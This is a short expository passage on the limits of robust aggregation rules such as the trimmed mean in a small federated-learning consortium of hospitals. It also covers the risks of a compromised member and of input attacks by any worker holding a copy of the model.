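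Robust rules are also harder to use with few members. With five hospitals and $f=1$, a trimmed mean drops two of the five values for each weight, often including the value from a hospital with unusual patients. With $f=2$, only the middle value remains. If three of the five are hostile, no rule can help. The members of a consortium are few and known, so they can sign contracts and inspect each other's systems. That probably makes deliberate sabotage less likely, but an outsider who breaks into one hospital's computers gains that hospital's full share of influence over the shared model.

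The attacker's share of the workers hardly matters for attacks on the finished model's inputs, because every worker receives a copy of the model. Xiong and colleagues point out that one current or former worker is enough for such an attack.
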